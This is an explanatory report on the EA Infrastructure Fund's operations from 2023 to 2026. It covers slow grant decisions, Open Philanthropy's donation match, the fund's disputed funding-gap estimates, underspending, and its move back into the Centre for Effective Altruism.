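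FTX's collapse contributed to these losses indirectly. According to EA Funds, both Parikh and Open Philanthropy had become more interested in having a clearly independent grantmaker since the Future Fund shut down. To create some distance between the two organizations, Open Philanthropy's employees, including Daniel, who had chaired EAIF, gave up their leadership positions at EA Funds. The effect was more direct at LTFF, where one manager left because serving on Effective Ventures' board after the collapse took too much time.

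EA Funds apologised on its application form for slow decisions, which it attributed to an "unprecedentedly high load". LTFF and the animal welfare fund used the same form, so the statement may not apply to EAIF. EAIF was receiving about half as many applications per month as in early 2023, and the load was probably high mainly because so few people were left to share it.

From June 2023 to March 2024, half of EAIF's applicants heard back within 27 days, but the average wait was 42 days because some waited far longer. The median time for grants that EAIF paid out was 57 days. Elsewhere on its website, EA Funds said that applicants usually got a decision within 21 days.

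In *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, a 2024 forum discussion, an applicant who wanted to provide mental health support said they had needed an answer by 24 November 2023 and had stopped taking new clients because they expected a grant. Barnes apologised for not making his first decision until 20 November and his final recommendation until 30 November. Legal questions then delayed the application further, because a charity has to show that such a grant benefits the public. EAIF turned down the original proposal at the end of January and was still discussing a different version with its lawyers in March.

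Parikh disputed parts of this account. He said the reply times he had given for EAIF were targets, not promises, but accepted that he should have made this clearer. Several other applicants described similar delays in 2023, including some at LTFF. One thought a wait of a few months was reasonable and objected only to the form's misleading promises of a quick reply.

Parikh also reported that, across all of EA Funds, applications from the previous 90 days had taken 25 days on average, and that applicants who filled in an anonymous feedback form rated the processing time at 4.58 out of 5. As a commenter pointed out, the 25-day average left out anyone who had been waiting longer than 90 days, so it couldn't reflect a delay of four months. Parikh agreed that a few very late decisions made the experience much worse. Besceli later wrote that EAIF had struggled to meet its deadlines, and he made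 this the main focus of his work.

Lack of time may also have affected which projects got funded. In the January 2024 question session, one manager wrote that applicants with recognisable credentials or ties to the community often took much less time to evaluate than strangers. A manager with an hour and a half might therefore turn down an unfamiliar applicant who would have cleared the bar after a closer look, which would lower the acceptance rate even if the bar stayed the same. But short evaluations did not always end in rejection. In the same period, EAIF gave about $16,000 to a doctor who planned to change careers, probably to work on biosecurity, although the managers had not had time to check some details of the plan.

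## The 2023 funding gap and what became of it

On 2 August 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to EAIF with donation matching. It would add two dollars for every dollar that other donors gave to EAIF or LTFF over the next six months, up to $3.5 million per fund. Max Daniel, who worked for Open Philanthropy, stepped down as EAIF chair the same day. When EA Funds announced the changes, it warned donors that EAIF expected to be millions of dollars short.

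### Why the two organisations separated

Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the separation earlier that year. Parikh hoped it would make small projects less dependent on one funder and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. He also wanted EA Funds to be free to try things that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. Both organizations wanted to limit the harm each could do to the other's reputation.

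Claire Zabel, who wrote Open Philanthropy's part of the announcement, wanted the two funds to have time to find other backers while they kept supporting strong applicants. Open Philanthropy liked having other grantmakers who might notice what it had missed, but it also wanted to save money for the projects it thought best. Zabel cautioned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement of the funds.

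Before the match, Linch pointed out, an extra dollar from a donor might have led Open Philanthropy to give EA Funds a dollar less and spend it on its other projects. With the match, that dollar brought in two more from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would not match anyone who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give over $20 million a year to the wider field, because it didn't want the funds to depend on another major donor.

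Parikh expected to spend much more time on fundraising and to turn down projects that other funders would consider good enough. He also thought it would be hard to replace the departing chairs. One reader suggested finding successors before the chairs left. EAIF did not manage this, and Parikh was still its interim chair the following spring.

Another reader asked Parikh, who posts as calebp, how he would bring more diverse perspectives into grantmaking, the first benefit the announcement listed. Parikh replied that he had no explicit plans to, though he expected to decide some grants differently from Open Philanthropy and would consider people's worldviews when hiring. The reader thought this made the announcement a little misleading, and Parikh accepted the criticism.

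A volunteer organiser proposed offering good applicants a third of what they had asked for instead of rejecting them. Parikh said the managers already adjusted budgets, but worried that some applicants would feel unable to refuse a bad deal. He guessed that EA Funds spent about 100 times as much time evaluating grants as raising money, and thought it should do more fundraising.

### How EAIF calculated the gap

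Linch calculated that EAIF needed $5 million over six months: $4.8 million for grants, based on the $800,000 a month the fund thought it could spend well, and $200,000 for its share of EA Funds' running costs. Based only on past trends, Parikh expected individuals to give about $400,000. Open Philanthropy's match would raise this to $1.2 million, leaving a gap of $3.8 million. Donors could close the gap by giving about $1.3 million more, since Open Philanthropy would add the other $2.5 million.

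The August announcement gives the gap as $3.6 million because it leaves out running costs. The $4.4 million in Linch's appeal is the amount EAIF and LTFF together hoped to raise from the public before matching. EAIF's share was $1.7 million.

The size of the gap depends mostly on the $800,000 figure, which EA Funds reached by estimating how much of EAIF's past spending would have met Open Philanthropy's bar for community-building grants. Linch wrote that the estimate relied on fairly brief input from Open Philanthropy. Linch had not checked whether Open Philanthropy agreed with it.

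The target was about 85% of what EAIF had recommended per month in 2022, but the fund had slowed since then. Its grants in the first five months of 2023 came to about $2 million, or $400,000 a month. At that rate, the same calculation gives a gap of $1.4 million. This may be too low, since the managers might have approved more if they had not been expecting a shortage. Still, more than half of the published gap came from assuming that EAIF could double that rate and find enough projects above its bar.

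### What more money would have bought

In October 2023 Linch described grants that EAIF might make at four levels of funding. The examples are fictional blends of real grants, and each level adds to the ones listed before it.

| Money for six months | Examples of grants EAIF might add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $25,000 for a podcast on new ideas from several causes; $6,000 for a biology PhD student to spend a month at a US think tank |
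| $1 million | $45,000 for someone to run a group for professionals in a US tech hub; $35,000 to introduce first-year college students to effective altruism; $12,000 for a national coordinator in Colombia; $9,000 for a student magazine |
| $5 million | $170,000 for a website in Singapore that raises money for global health charities; $75,000 to help biomedical engineers and scientists have more impact; $40,000 to house 15 student interns; $15,000 for a shared workspace in a European city; $11,000 to repeat a study of the movement's public image |
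| $10 million | $500,000 for a four-person organisation that compares causes; $120,000 for open-source conference software; $10,000 for a new Vietnamese group's social media |

EAIF then had about $1.5 million in reserve or promised, enough to fund everything in the first two levels and about $500,000 of the third. A reader asked how much good Linch expected each example to do. Donors could see what their money might buy, but without such estimates they could not tell how much worse the third level was than the second.

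### Where the shortage came from

Linch and Parikh attributed the low donations to the FTX crash, which had also left other organisations competing for money, and to a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. These factors probably did reduce donations, but they can't account for a gap of several million dollars, because Parikh expected individuals to give EAIF $67,000 a month in 2023, only $60,000 less than the monthly average of about $127,000 in 2021.

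Open Philanthropy's change would reduce the fund's income far more than the drop in individual giving. Open Philanthropy had supplied 84% of the fund's money in 2022, or about $790,000 a month if that share applies to all the grants EAIF recommended. Matching the donations Parikh expected would add only $133,000 a month. The loss would be about eleven times the drop in individual giving, or more than four times if Open Philanthropy actually gave half the estimated amount in 2022.

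Ville and Jona, who surveyed the movement's funding in autumn 2023, also attributed EAIF's gap partly to its new relationship with Open Philanthropy. They estimated that the Future Fund's collapse had cost the wider movement several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding.

LTFF faced the same crash and markets as EAIF and had the same match. By 21 December 2023, LTFF had used all $3.5 million of its matching funds, while EAIF had used only $1.3 million. EAIF must therefore have been harder to raise money for. One likely reason is that community building had lost some of its appeal after FTX, while interest in AI safety was growing. EA Funds also admitted that donors struggled to tell what EAIF was trying to achieve.

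### Why EAIF spent so little

The appeal still did much better than Parikh's default forecast. Zhang and colleagues reported that individuals had given about $1.2 million since the end of August 2023. Open Philanthropy matched about $1 million of this, which brought the total to $3.2 million and left about $1.5 million of the match unused.

Yet EAIF paid out only $1,386,854 between mid-June 2023 and the end of March 2024, or about $146,000 a month, less than a fifth of the rate it had told donors it could use. When the report came out that spring, the fund had about $2.3 million in reserve, enough for almost 16 months at that pace. Some of this was probably committed, because the managers had approved about $311,000 in grants that EA Funds had not yet paid. The largest, $168,000 for the think tank Rethink Priorities to improve a tool for comparing spending across causes, was waiting for due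 diligence.

Late arrival alone does not explain why the money went unspent. By mid-September 2023, donations, firm promises and matching funds already totaled about $1.5 million, slightly more than EAIF paid out in the whole nine and a half months.

Caution explains some of the low spending. The fund had lost its main source of income, and Open Philanthropy had promised nothing beyond January, so it made sense to keep a reserve. But spending stayed low after the worry about money had eased. In November 2024 the fund had $3.3 million available and told donors that more money would not change its immediate decisions (EA Infrastructure Fund, 2024). It expected to make only about $1.4 million in grants that year.

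A lack of suitable applications is a better explanation. EAIF was receiving about half as many as in early 2023, and most were small. The managers fully evaluated 173 applications in the nine and a half months and approved 49, with an average grant of about $35,000. Approving all 173 at that average would have cost about $6 million, or $630,000 a month, still well below the $800,000 target. The total could have been higher, since rejected applicants may have wanted larger sums. But EAIF probably couldn't have come near its target with the applications it had, even with much lower standards.

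The fund gave a similar explanation in November 2024. It had mostly waited for people to apply, and its bar was higher than before. The vast majority of applicants had projects with no more than two full-time staff and wanted less than $150,000. New funders may also have drawn some applicants away. Ville and Jona counted five that had started in 2023, but the one closest to EAIF's work, Meta Charity Funders, planned to give only $500,000 to $1.5 million that year.

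Some of the grants also suggest that the managers had not run out of money for better projects. EAIF was spending at roughly the $1 million rate, yet it gave $23,000 for an Amsterdam office, which resembles the shared workspace Linch had put in the $5 million level. It also gave Rethink Priorities $15,000 for surveys of the movement's mood after FTX, much like the study of the movement's public image at the same level. Rethink Priorities had asked for $29,600, but the managers thought organisations with their own questions for the survey should pay the rest, a reason that would have applied even with plenty of money. Some resemblance is natural, since Linch's examples drew on real grants, and the levels were only a rough guide.

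The fund received few applications partly because its managers, who shared about a quarter of a full-time post, had little time to look for projects. In the months leading up to May 2025 they did look, spending less than a week of full-time work on writing to promising people, publishing a forum post and running a conference workshop. One applicant said this outreach had persuaded her to apply, and EAIF gave $280,265 to her new service for advising very wealthy donors. That is about a fifth of what the fund had paid out in the nine and a half months to March 2024.

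### The principles-first plan

EAIF also planned to narrow its scope. In *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Parikh and Zhang (2023) wrote that the fund had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million since the start of 2020 without a clear overall aim. Its managers had to compare, for example, a career in global health with one devoted to the long-term future. Donors had trouble judging the fund's work, and this mattered more now that the fund relied on individual donors with little time to investigate it.

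Parikh and Zhang tested the new scope, which favoured work not tied to a single cause, on 12 of the October examples. Seven still qualified, two were unclear, and three did not qualify: the biology student, the Singapore website and the programmes for biomedical engineers. The grant to the biology student had been among the fund's highest priorities two months earlier, and Parikh now thought LTFF should consider such a grant.

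Global health projects had no such alternative. A commenter pointed out that EA Funds' global health fund was not taking applications, so groups and fundraisers devoted to that cause might have nowhere to apply. Linch agreed this was the most important short-term problem, but thought that fund's donors might feel betrayed if much of their money went to such indirect work. Parikh doubted that funding it would beat giving to GiveWell's recommended charities.

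The commenter replied that a few dollars per student could change how people give for years, because campus groups get their volunteers and rooms for free. Parikh answered that a global health group would have to do more for global health than existing effective altruism groups did, and that he had not come across any good global health groups. He shared another reader's worry that applicants would relabel single-cause projects to fit the new scope.

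The plan probably did little to reduce spending before April 2024. Parikh and Zhang published it in December, when the period was more than half over, and did not intend to test the new approach until the second quarter of 2024. In the meantime, they planned to give some projects a final "exit" grant. EAIF also paid $312,304, more than a fifth of the total, to related groups with a particular focus, such as policy or rationality. The announcement may have put off some applicants, but the fund was already spending slowly in 2023.

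### A surplus, then another shortage

By May 2025 the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) was telling donors that it could use more money again. Its outreach had worked, and Open Philanthropy had stepped back from some areas, so established organisations were turning to EAIF. It gave $393,510 to one such organisation, whose former participants had published AI alignment papers at leading conferences. EAIF expected to make about $2.5 million in grants in 2025, with an 80% chance of a total between $1 million and $4 million.

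Besceli (2025) reported in November that EAIF had made 34 grants worth $2.4 million so far that year, compared with 40 worth $1.4 million in all of 2024. Spending rose because the average grant doubled to about $71,000, which fits the earlier explanation that small applications had kept spending low.

The fund had $1.3 million left and expected this to fall to $0.9 million by the end of the year. To match its expected 2025 spending of $2.8 million, it would need another $1.9 million for 2026. This estimate is more modest than the one from 2023 because it is based on EAIF's actual spending, but it leaves out future donations. The balances Besceli reported suggest that the fund had received roughly $700,000 over the previous year. The same income in 2026 would reduce the shortfall to about $1.2 million.

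### Back inside the Centre for Effective Altruism

EA Funds rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism, where it had begun, on 1 July 2025. Effective Ventures was closing down, and EA Funds had only two full-time employees to handle grants in several countries. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* explained that the Centre could provide legal and financial staff. The move also paused the processing of new grants for two months.

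Donations to EAIF remain reserved for its grants. But the Centre runs its own events, courses and group support, and some EAIF applicants compete with these. Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that grantmakers might favour the Centre's interests in ways they could not fully correct. Open Philanthropy no longer paid for EA Funds' grantmaking but still supported its running costs.

In February 2026, *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026) described EAIF as being in "maintenance mode" until it had a full-time leader. The search began in April with the Centre for Effective Altruism's *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, in which the new director of EA Funds admitted that some applicants had waited too long and that the funds had done too little fundraising. The Animal Welfare Fund's annual fundraising had risen from roughly $3 million to $10 million after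 it got a full-time head, and the director hoped EAIF could do something similar. EAIF's new head would have to work out what the fund should focus on.

That person will also oversee the Centre's grants to professional city and national groups. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*, Coefficient Giving's money for those grants will stay separate, so it won't reduce EAIF's shortfall.

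The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with a fund for work on transformative AI. In the announcement, the fund's departing leader wrote that grants to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy could create legal risks for the Centre. Over time, these risks had limited which grants the leader was willing to consider. EAIF also funds individuals, so its next head may face some of the same limits.

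The Centre for Effective Altruism was still looking for someone to head the fund in the summer, when the movement's *Opportunities Board* listed the job with a deadline of 11 August. A recruitment site still showed the *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund* advert three months after reposting it, though job sites often leave old adverts up.
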